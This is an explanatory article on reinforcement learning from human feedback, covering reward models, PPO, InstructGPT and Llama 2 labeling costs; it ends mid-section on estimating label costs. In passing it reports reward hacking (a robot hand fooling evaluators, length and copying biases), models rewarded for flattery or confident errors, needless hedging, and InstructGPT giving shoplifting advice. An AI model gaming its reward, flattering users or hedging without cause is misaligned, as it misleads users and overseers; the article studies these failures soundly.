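# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: how it works, how it fails and what it costs compared with the alternatives

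## What reinforcement learning from human feedback is and where its costs arise

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. People compare two or more of the system's outputs and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict those choices, and the system then learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind popularized the method in 2017 with experiments on simulated robots and video games, and it became famous through ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with it. RLHF is part of post-training, which is all the training a language model gets after its first long pass over web text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recalls that in early 2023 most of the interest in post-training was in RLHF, and now treats it as one component among several.

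### From continuing text to answering questions

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, engineers run the model over an enormous quantity of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a text of tokens $s_1, \dots, s_k$, the model's probability for the whole text is

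$$p_\theta(s) = \prod_{t=1}^{k} p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $s_{<t}$ for everything before token $t$. Training pushes this number up across the whole collection. Nobody has to label anything, because the text supplies the right answer at every step. Along the way the model acquires linguistic patterns, factual knowledge and some ability to reason, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain in a survey written for statisticians.

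Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because questions on web pages often appear in lists. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta, the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced "George W. Bush" and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by further training a Llama 3.1 model, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

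So the pretrained model had the fact but no tendency to give it as an answer. Fortune (2022) reported that customers of OpenAI's GPT-3 had the same problem. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the system might start writing similar requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trace this to the training objective. Predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, and a model can do the first very well and still do the second badly.

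The simplest repair is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which someone assembles prompts with good responses and the model is trained to imitate those responses. The training objective is still next-token prediction, but engineers usually leave the prompt out of the loss calculation so that the model learns to produce answers and not questions. This works well enough that every later stage builds on it. For a narrow purpose such as polite chat, a small, careful set of examples can work well.

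But good example answers take skilled people a long time to write, and for qualities such as tone, harmlessness or creativity there is no single correct response to copy, as Liu and colleagues point out. SFT also trains the model to reproduce one given text token by token, so it gives the model no information about which answers to avoid or which of two decent answers is better.

In OpenAI's early experiment on summaries, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on human judgments outperformed one with 12 billion trained only by imitation. Some of that advantage came from length, because the labelers (the people who judge the answers) tended to prefer longer summaries. The models drifted to the longest length allowed, and the preference for their summaries shrank once the researchers controlled for length.

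### Policy, reward and update

Reinforcement learning replaces the example answer with a score. The policy is the rule that chooses actions, the reward is a number that rates the result, and the update changes the policy so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that starts by switching the heater on and off at random. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise, and over many trials it learns to heat the room when it is cold.

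For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible answer. The model receives a prompt and writes a complete answer, which gets one reward. The update then makes the tokens in that answer more or less probable. The next prompt is unrelated to the last. Nobody needs to write example answers, because the policy learns from the scores of its own attempts. Most developers add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's answer probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model. This discourages large changes in response to a faulty reward.

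The designer of a thermostat can write its reward in one line of code, but a reward for helpful answers is much harder to write. In February 2025 Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and both wrote presentable ones. A reader will probably prefer one of them, but there is no formula for which one it should be. Training a model on a formula that counted rhymes or rewarded cheerful words would soon produce strange poems.

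### Why people compare answers

RLHF gets its reward from people because they can often recognize good behaviour that they could neither define nor produce. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They note that a bare yes-or-no answer is an exception, because checking it is about as hard as finding it. If the user also wants an explanation, evaluation is again easier than producing the answer, since an explanation is usually easier to check than to devise.

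The assumption weakens as tasks get harder. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which people looking for critical errors in a model's summaries missed more than half of them, even with no time limit. The paper classes this as a fundamental limitation, meaning that no improvement within RLHF would fully remove it. Judging the summaries may still have been easier than writing them, but it was not reliable.

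Human judgments are usually collected as preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label for which is better. Because the label is relative, both answers may be wrong, and the preferred one may only be less wrong or more clearly written. Developers could ask people to score each answer out of ten instead, but people find it hard to apply a scale consistently, and one person may give a seven to an answer that another gives a five.

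### The 2017 experiments

Researchers had trained systems on human ratings before 2017, but mostly on small problems, because a reinforcement learning system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience and no one can score all of it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round this by training a model to score the policy's behaviour in the person's place. Such a model, now called a reward model, learns from labels, and its scores serve as the training signal.

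Three processes ran at the same time. The policy acted in its simulated world and trained on the scores from the current reward model. Software picked pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and showed them to a person, who chose the better clip, called it a tie or declined to compare them. The reward model trained on all the choices so far. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's experience, and the reward model scored the rest.

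In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright, from about 900 comparisons. These took less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy went through roughly 70 hours of simulated experience. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), its researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and the resulting flip was much less elegant. The researchers gave the backflip feedback themselves, so the result doesn't show what hired labelers could do. Contractors did most of the labeling on the standard test tasks, which included eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. On the robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Results on the Atari games were mixed, and in Qbert the policy trained on human labels never got past the first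 level.

In the same work, people gave comparisons more consistently than absolute scores. On the robotics tasks, a reward model that predicted comparisons worked much better than one that predicted scores, but on the Atari games neither was reliably better.

Two failures from these experiments recur in other forms in language models. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. On Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played endless identical rallies. Collecting new labels during training prevented this, so labeling is a recurring expense. In the other failure, a robot hand that was meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the evaluators into thinking it had taken hold. Getting a high reward without doing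 what the reward was meant to measure is called reward hacking. OpenAI fixed this case by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to see.

Researchers applied the method to language models two years later. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes using 60,000 human labels to train GPT-2 to summarize. The researchers had asked the labelers only to make sure that the summaries were accurate. The labelers preferred sentences copied straight from the source, which are always accurate, so the model learned to copy, although the researchers did not share that preference.

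### The parts a developer can drop

Casper and colleagues define RLHF as three connected processes: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimizing the policy against that reward model. All three serve one aim, which is to make the system behave as people prefer. A developer can remove any of these four parts, the aim included, without abandoning everything else.

| Part removed | One way to do without it | What remains |
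|---|---|---|
| Human labels | AI feedback (RLAIF): a model does the comparing | Reward model, reinforcement learning, the aim of matching preferences |
| Learned reward model | Direct preference optimization (DPO): training on the preference pairs themselves | Preference labels and the aim; the reinforcement learning step goes too |
| Reinforcement learning | Rejection sampling: the reward model picks the best of several answers, and the policy imitates it | Labels, reward model, the aim |
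| Aim of matching preferences | A verifiable reward: a rule or test, such as a matching final answer or code that passes its tests | Reinforcement learning |

Saying that a developer "does without RLHF" can mean any row of this table, and the rows have little in common. DPO keeps the preferences but drops the reinforcement learning, while training with a verifiable reward keeps the reinforcement learning but drops the preferences. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many people argued that RLHF had become unnecessary. Whether they were right depends a good deal on which part of RLHF they meant.

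Human judgment still shapes the preferences when a model replaces human labelers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes AI feedback as using a large pretrained model as the source of preferences. Someone still chooses that model and decides what to ask it, and the model learned what people tend to like from text that people wrote. Keeping human labelers doesn't settle whose preferences count, either. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and themselves, and not to "human values" in any broader sense.

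Using a verifiable reward is the biggest departure from RLHF because it changes what the training is for. A test can establish that a program runs or that a sum is right, but not whether the explanation was clear or whether the model should have helped at all. A developer who also wants those qualities needs another signal for them, which will look more like a preference.

### Five kinds of cost

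The most visible cost is labels. A developer has to find and screen people, write detailed instructions that cover awkward cases, and check the work. Lambert reports that preference data works best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so a new model tends to need new comparisons. A developer with a fixed budget also has to choose what to have labeled. Casper and colleagues note that long conversations take more effort to judge, and a developer who leaves them out will have a model less well trained for them.

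The next cost is computing. Reinforcement learning has to generate and score fresh answers throughout training, with several models running together, while SFT reads through a file of examples. This computing was once small compared with pretraining. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reported that the whole procedure used less than 2% of the computing and data that pretraining had used. The company explained that the training mostly "unlocks" abilities the model already has. That explanation fits the 2006 president example, but it fits recent practice less well, since developers now spend much more on reinforcement learning and use it to build up long chains of reasoning. Counting only the final run also understates the total. Lambert estimates that working out a post-training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the computing of the last few runs.

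Much of that experimenting is engineering effort, which should be counted separately from computing because a small team may be able to rent computers but lack people who can make the method work. Reinforcement learning needs far more infrastructure than SFT or DPO, and there is no settled best practice for training reward models. Developers repeat runs with different settings and random seeds and keep the best result. Developing Tülu 3 involved on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations on small models before the final model.

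Training can also make a model worse at something it used to do well. OpenAI's researchers call this lost ability an "alignment tax", and OpenAI worried that developers would be less likely to use the training if it made models worse at tasks people care about. Leike and colleagues had similarly argued in 2018 that aligned systems should cost no more and perform no worse than others, so that nobody has a reason to build unaligned ones. Abilities can also decline without reinforcement learning. Alibaba's Qwen team found in 2023 that DPO raised its models' scores with human judges but lowered them on benchmarks, and Lambert describes developers who pushed reinforcement learning or DPO too far in pursuit of chat scores and damaged their models' mathematics and coding.

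The last kind of cost is harm from failures, much of which falls on users. A reward model learns what people approve of, which is not always what is good for them. Casper and colleagues warn that this rewards answers that flatter the listener or sound confident when they are wrong. Budgets don't record these harms in advance, so they are easy to leave out when comparing RLHF with a cheaper method. It is just as easy to leave out the harms from a model trained without RLHF, which may ignore instructions or produce something dangerous.

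Reducing one of these costs can leave the others unchanged or raise them. A developer who replaces labelers with a model still has to run the reinforcement learning, and one who switches to DPO still needs preference pairs. Feedback from a product's users is almost free, and Casper and colleagues expected companies to turn to it to save money. They also expected some of it to be biased, or even submitted by people who want the model to misbehave.

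## InstructGPT: the method step by step

In January 2022 OpenAI made a family of models called InstructGPT the default on its API, the paid service that connects customers' software to its models. Ouyang and colleagues describe how they made InstructGPT in three steps from GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. First, GPT-3 learns to imitate answers that people wrote. Then a reward model learns from people's rankings of several answers to the same prompt. Finally, proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, trains the model from the first step to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The versions on the API used the same human feedback but a slightly different training method.

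### Forty labelers and three datasets

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to do the labeling through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and looked for roughly 75% agreement, so candidates whose judgments matched the researchers' had a better chance of being hired.

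Most prompts came from customers who had tried an earlier InstructGPT model on OpenAI's Playground, a web page for experimenting with models. OpenAI notified them there that it might train on what they typed. The researchers took at most 200 prompts from any one user and filtered out personal information. They also split the data by customer, so that nobody's prompts appeared in both the training and test data. Labelers wrote prompts for the very first InstructGPT model, because customers rarely sent plain instructions to a model that couldn't follow them.

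| Step | Training prompts | Source of the prompts | What the labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 from labelers, 1,430 from customers | An example answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 from labelers, 26,584 from customers | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| PPO | 31,144 | All from customers | Nothing |

The SFT figure somewhat overstates how much the labelers wrote, because the researchers turned some of the labelers' instructions into several training examples each. PPO needed prompts but no labels, because the already trained reward model scored the outputs.

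### Demonstrations and fine-tuning

The researchers trained the SFT models for 16 passes through the example answers. After one pass, the models were already getting worse at predicting example answers they hadn't seen, which is usually a sign to stop training. But further passes kept improving both the reward model's scores and people's ratings, so the researchers continued and chose the final SFT models by reward model score. The models that went on to PPO were trained for only two passes, with 10% pretraining text mixed in.

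### Turning rankings into a score

For the reward model, a labeler saw four to nine answers to one prompt, rated each from 1 to 7 and then ranked them, with ties allowed. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ preference pairs, so four answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. Ranking is much less work than making each comparison separately, because the labeler reads each answer only once. The 33,207 prompts yield about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, minus the ties, which the researchers discarded.

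Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, though, and give less information than the same number of independent judgments. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, because each answer could appear in up to eight separate updates. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update, which also saved computing because the model then had to process each answer only once.

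To learn from the pairs, the reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

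Here $y_w$ is the answer the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the other one. The function $\sigma$ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 when the scores are equal. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters $\theta$ to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

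where $\binom{K}{2}$ is the number of pairs from the prompt and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average.

Suppose the reward model scores one answer 1.2 and another 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a labeler prefers the first answer is $\sigma(1)$, or about 73%. If the labeler does prefer it, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31. If the labeler picks the other answer, the loss is about 1.31, and its gradient with respect to the score difference is nearly three times as large, with the opposite sign.

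Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same probability and loss. As Liu and colleagues explain, comparisons can reveal only differences in reward, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale so that the labelers' own example answers scored 0 on average.

The Bradley-Terry model also gives each answer a single score for everybody, so it treats disagreement between people as noise. The labelers agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons, and to save money the researchers had most comparisons labeled by only one person. In a separate test, they divided the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labelers in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. The small drop suggests that the models had learned preferences that the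 labelers shared. Much higher accuracy would have been hard to reach because the labelers themselves agreed only about 73% of the time.

The reward model was a GPT-3 model, with the layer that produces token probabilities replaced by one that produces a single number. It had 6 billion parameters regardless of the policy's size. A version with 175 billion might predict choices better, but its training was less stable and using it would have made PPO require much more compute.

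### The objective and its KL penalty

In the last step the policy starts as a copy of the SFT model and writes answers to customers' prompts. Training adjusts the policy's parameters $\phi$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\phi}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)} \,\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\phi(x)\big].$$

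The term $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for an answer the policy has just written. The next term, the KL penalty, compares the probability of that answer under the policy, $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$, with its probability under the frozen SFT model. When the two probabilities are equal, their ratio is 1, the logarithm of the ratio is 0 and the penalty is zero. Averaged over the policy's answers, this logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

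The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the policy is penalized for moving away from the SFT model. InstructGPT used 0.02, and the penalty adds up over an answer. If the policy makes each of 100 tokens twice as probable as the SFT model does, the logarithm of the ratio is about 69 and the penalty is about 1.4, which is more than the gap between the two answers in the earlier example. The researchers found that people's ratings were best with $\beta$ at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. They included the penalty to limit overoptimization, in which a policy trained too hard against a reward model gets higher scores while its answers get worse.

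The final term rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary pretraining text well. Its weight, $\gamma$, was 27.8. The researchers added the term to repair damage that the rest of the training had done to other abilities.

### How PPO changes the policy

The objective doesn't specify how to adjust billions of parameters to increase it. A single reward for an answer of several hundred tokens doesn't show which tokens earned it, and a large update after a few lucky answers could ruin the policy. PPO deals with both problems. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed it on simulated robots and Atari games, some years before anyone used it to train a chatbot.

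Each round begins with the policy writing a batch of answers. The reward model scores them, and the software subtracts the KL charge token by token. A further network, called the critic or value function, estimates at every point in an answer how much reward is still to come. The difference between the reward that actually came and this estimate is the advantage. In its simplest form,

$$\hat A_t = R_t - V(s_t),$$

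where $s_t$ is the prompt and the answer so far, $V(s_t)$ is the critic's estimate and $R_t$ is the reward that followed, after KL charges. If the critic expected 0.5 halfway through an answer and the rest of it brought in 1.0, the advantage is 0.5, and the policy should make the next token more likely. Schulman and colleagues use a more general formula, which can also draw on the critic's estimates at later points.

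The policy then updates on the batch, raising the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowering that of tokens with negative advantage. The critic also updates, so that its next estimates are closer to the actual rewards. Then the policy generates new answers for the next round. InstructGPT's training used about 256,000 answers in batches of 512, or about 500 rounds, and each prompt was used about eight times.

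Generating answers is slow, so it pays to make several updates from each batch. But after one update the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers, and Schulman and colleagues found that repeated updates on the same data often changed the policy destructively. PPO therefore keeps track of how far each token's probability has moved since the batch was written,

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

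where $a_t$ is the token and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the policy that wrote it. It then maximizes

$$L = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big].$$

The clip function keeps $\rho_t$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. InstructGPT uses $\epsilon = 0.2$. If a token had a probability of 0.10 and its advantage is 0.5, raising the probability to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further in the same round does not improve it any more. If the advantage is −0.5, lowering the probability improves the objective only down to 0.08.

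Taking the minimum lets PPO correct updates that go the wrong way. Suppose updates for other tokens have raised the probability of the token with the negative advantage to 0.15. The clipped term would be −0.6 and the unclipped term −0.75. PPO uses the lower value, which keeps falling as the probability rises, so training still pushes the probability back down.

Schulman and colleagues tested versions of the algorithm on seven simulated robotics tasks, scoring each on a scale where 0 was a random policy and 1 the best result. The version with clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74. The version with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39, mostly because of a very low score on one task.

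That penalty, like clipping, measured the distance from the previous round's policy, whereas InstructGPT's KL penalty measures it from the SFT model, which never changes. A policy can stay within the clipping limit in each of 500 rounds and still end up far from where it started, so the researchers used both clipping and the KL penalty.

### Four networks in memory

| Network | What it does | Starts as | Changes during PPO |
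|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the answers | SFT model | Yes |
| Reference model | Supplies probabilities for the KL penalty | SFT model | No |
| Reward model | Scores finished answers | Result of the second step | No |
| Critic | Estimates the reward still to come | Copy of the reward model | Yes |

Every round uses all four networks. *HetRL* (2025) describes the policy generating answers, the other three networks each processing the finished answers, and then the policy and the critic training. Keeping all four loaded avoids repeatedly moving very large files, but it takes a lot of memory, most of it for the two networks in training. Besides its weights, a network in training needs room for the proposed change to each weight and for running averages that steady the changes. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) counts 18 bytes per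 parameter for a network in training and 2 for a frozen one. At those rates, four networks of 7 billion parameters each need about 280 gigabytes in total, 2.2 times as much as SFT. In *Efficient RLHF* (2023), Santacroce, Lu and colleagues put the ratio at more than three and thought it made PPO infeasible for most practitioners.

At 18 bytes per parameter for a network being trained and 2 for a frozen one, the largest InstructGPT policy and its reference model would take 3,500 gigabytes. The critic and reward model, at 6 billion parameters each, would add only 120. If all four networks had 175 billion parameters, they would take 7,000 gigabytes. The researchers chose the small reward model partly for stability, but it also cut the memory roughly in half.

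One base network can fill all four roles. Santacroce and colleagues froze the original weights and trained only small add-on matrices, a technique called LoRA. Switching the add-ons off turns the policy back into its reference model, and the critic uses a second set of add-ons. For a model of 7 billion parameters, LoRA cut memory use from an estimated 220 gigabytes to about 70, which fits on a single large graphics processor (GPU).

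### What the labelers preferred

The main test used prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Labelers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They chose the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT over GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt began with worked examples meant to make it follow instructions. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best such opening.

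GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, so these figures include the effect of the demonstrations as well as that of the reward model and PPO. A fairer measure of the reward model and PPO is the comparison between InstructGPT and the SFT model, both with 175 billion parameters. InstructGPT won 73% of the time, a large gain over imitation alone.

To test whether the policy had merely learned to please the 40 people who trained it, the researchers hired a second set of labelers who had supplied no training data. These labelers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, but they came from the same two companies and did the same sort of paid work, so the result is weak evidence of what the wider public would prefer. Customers had written the prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were much the same on prompts that customers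 had sent to GPT-3 itself.

InstructGPT also made things up less than GPT-3. On tasks such as summarizing, where an answer should contain only information from the source, 21% of its answers included invented information, against 41% of GPT-3's. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the largest InstructGPT gave answers that were both true and informative 69% of the time, against 25% for GPT-3. The gap narrowed to 32% against 24% when the prompt also told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain, partly because InstructGPT then tended to decline to answer. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in the preprint that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers on TruthfulQA "about twice as often" as GPT-3, but in the version published at the NeurIPS conference they wrote only "more often".

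The results on toxic language were weaker. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, and about as many when it didn't. When the prompt asked for offensive language, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3, with an average toxicity score of 0.40 against 0.29 at the largest size. On two tests of social bias it was no better than GPT-3. A model that follows instructions well will also follow harmful ones. Asked how to steal from a grocery store, InstructGPT suggested ways to disguise the goods and bribe an employee. The researchers had also told the labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling the training data, though they reversed that order for the final evaluations.

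Some of InstructGPT's milder faults may also come from the labeling. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that the result couldn't be predicted accurately and listed factors such as the weight of the ball. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this hedging came from their instructions to labelers, which told them to reward humility about what one knows. If so, the reward model learned to score cautious answers highly even when the question didn't call for caution.

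### The alignment tax

PPO made the model worse at several standard tests. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models with no worked examples in the prompt. "PPO with mix" is PPO with the pretraining term in the objective, the version the researchers called InstructGPT.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
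| DROP (questions needing simple arithmetic) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), % | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

These losses are the alignment tax that worried OpenAI. Reinforcement learning caused most of the loss in translation and on SQuADv2, but SFT caused nearly all of the loss on DROP. A developer who stopped after SFT would therefore still have seen some scores fall.

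The pretraining mix recovered most of the performance lost during PPO, and on HellaSwag the model scored higher than GPT-3. Labelers' preferences hardly changed. The researchers also tried a simpler fix, raising the KL penalty, on the 1.3-billion model. Even at 100 times its normal strength, the penalty didn't restore the lost scores, and it reduced the reward considerably. Keeping the policy close to the SFT model couldn't restore what that model had itself forgotten. That wasn't the only reason the penalty failed, though, because these tests measured the policy's distance from the original GPT-3.

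The mix reversed most of the loss in ability, but it used eight pretraining examples for every answer in the reinforcement learning, which doubled the training time and raised the computing bill. When the researchers trained the 1.3-billion model for twice as long, still with the mix, its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP started above GPT-3's but fell slightly below them.

### Where the expense lay

Ouyang and colleagues report the computing used in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the computing done at a million billion operations per second for one day.

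| Training of the 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (GPT-3) | 3,640 | 100% |
| SFT | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| PPO with the pretraining mix | 60 | 1.6% |

Nearly all the computing OpenAI used for InstructGPT went into training GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for the kinds of task OpenAI's customers brought. PPO took about 12 times as much computing as SFT. Mixing in pretraining data doubled the training time, so perhaps half of PPO's computing went on limiting the alignment tax.

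A developer who starts from a pretrained model released by someone else doesn't have to do the 3,640 petaflop/s-days of pretraining, so the 60 for reinforcement learning become the main computing requirement. That figure was also low partly because the reward model was small and answers were limited to about 1,000 tokens, which may not be the case in other projects.

The 60 petaflop/s-days leave out the reward model's training, the trial runs and the labelers' pay. The researchers report that data collection and computing, including trial runs, cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3, but they don't give an amount. Meta's later work on Llama 2 is a better guide to what labels cost.

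### What later models kept

The scores are now mainly of historical interest, because they compare a 2020 model with later versions of it on tests that are of little use for judging current systems. The method, however, has lasted: Liu and colleagues' 2026 survey still describes SFT, a reward model and policy optimization as the stages that modern training typically follows, and lists PPO among the most widely adopted algorithms for policy optimization. Lambert notes that people now use "RLHF" for several overlapping methods, including DPO.

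Researchers still run PPO in nearly its 2022 form. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) used it with the same clipping value of 0.2, a KL penalty and a critic. It used a public reward model with 8 billion parameters, so the researchers could skip the second step and its labels.

Developers have more reason to remove the critic than any other part, because they have to train it alongside the policy and then discard it. In the experiments in *Follow the Winners* (2026), PPO needed four GPUs, while GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced to avoid using a critic, needed two. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) measured the GPU time needed to train a policy of 4 billion parameters. A run of 300 steps took 388 GPU-hours with ordinary PPO and 281 when a critic from an earlier run was kept frozen and also supplied the rewards. Training that earlier critic, along with the policy that both runs started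 from, had taken another 901 GPU-hours, so this method saves compute overall only if a developer can reuse the critic many times.

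## Llama 2 and the price of human preference labels

Meta did not publish what it paid for Llama 2's preference labels, but it described them in enough detail for outsiders to estimate the cost. Llama 2 is a family of language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, released in July 2023 along with conversational versions called Llama 2-Chat. According to the technical report, *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons of its own. Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness datasets together contained about 166,000.

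### What Meta bought

Meta first collected example answers written by people, and stopped after 27,540. Its researchers had compared 180 of them with the SFT model's own answers and were surprised to find that the model's were often about as good. They decided to put more of the annotation effort into comparisons between model answers.

For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers and chose one. The answers came from two versions of the model with different randomness settings, so that they would differ. The annotator also marked the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. That extra click let Meta get more out of each comparison. Its reward models used the same loss as InstructGPT's, with a margin $m$ added:

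$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l) - m\big).$$

The margin is larger when the annotator saw a larger difference between the two answers. If the reward model scores the preferred answer one point higher, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.69, so training pushes the scores further apart.

Meta collected separate labels for helpfulness and safety, because instructions for making a bomb can be both helpful and unsafe. It then trained a reward model on each. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model picked the annotator's choice 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On safety comparisons the gap was much smaller, with 64.5% for the safety model and 62.8% for the helpfulness model. Meta's researchers thought a single model would struggle to learn both, though these figures don't include a model trained equally on both.

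During PPO, the policy's reward was the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it was the helpfulness score. At that threshold, the safety model flagged only 55% of the unsafe answers in the test data, and 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe.

### Why labels go stale

The annotators' work arrived in weekly batches, and Lambert counts 14 stages of collection. Meta used the batches to train five successive versions of the chat model. For the first four, it used rejection sampling, training on the largest model's highest-scoring answers. For the last, it added PPO after rejection sampling.

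Meta's researchers collected new comparisons from the latest model before each round of training. Each version wrote different answers from the one before, and they found that a reward model's accuracy could fall quickly on answers unlike those in its training data. For example, if early models often ignore the question, the labels teach the reward model to prefer answers that address it. Once every answer does, those labels are little help in choosing between two relevant answers, one of which contains a subtle mistake.

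The new comparisons were also harder. *Llama 2*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, points out that annotators saw smaller differences between answers in later batches. The safety model agreed with annotators 94% of the time when they had called one safety answer significantly better, but only 55% of the time, close to chance, when they had called it negligibly better. A developer may therefore pay the same for a later label but learn less from it.

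Old labels still had some value. Meta kept public comparisons of other models' answers in its training data and saw no harm from them. But the reward model's accuracy was still rising with each new batch when collection ended, so Meta had no obvious point at which to stop buying labels.

The need for fresh answers also makes the purchase hard to organize. Lambert describes a small contract as worth about $500,000 and lasting six weeks. The buyer and the vendor spend the first weeks working out the instructions, and the buyer throws out more of the early batches than of later ones. Vendors schedule their workers weeks ahead, so a team whose model isn't ready can't simply postpone and may pay for comparisons of answers from a model it has already decided not to use.

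### An estimate of the bill

Multiplying Meta's comparisons by a price gives a rough budget. This is an estimate, because Meta has not disclosed the price.

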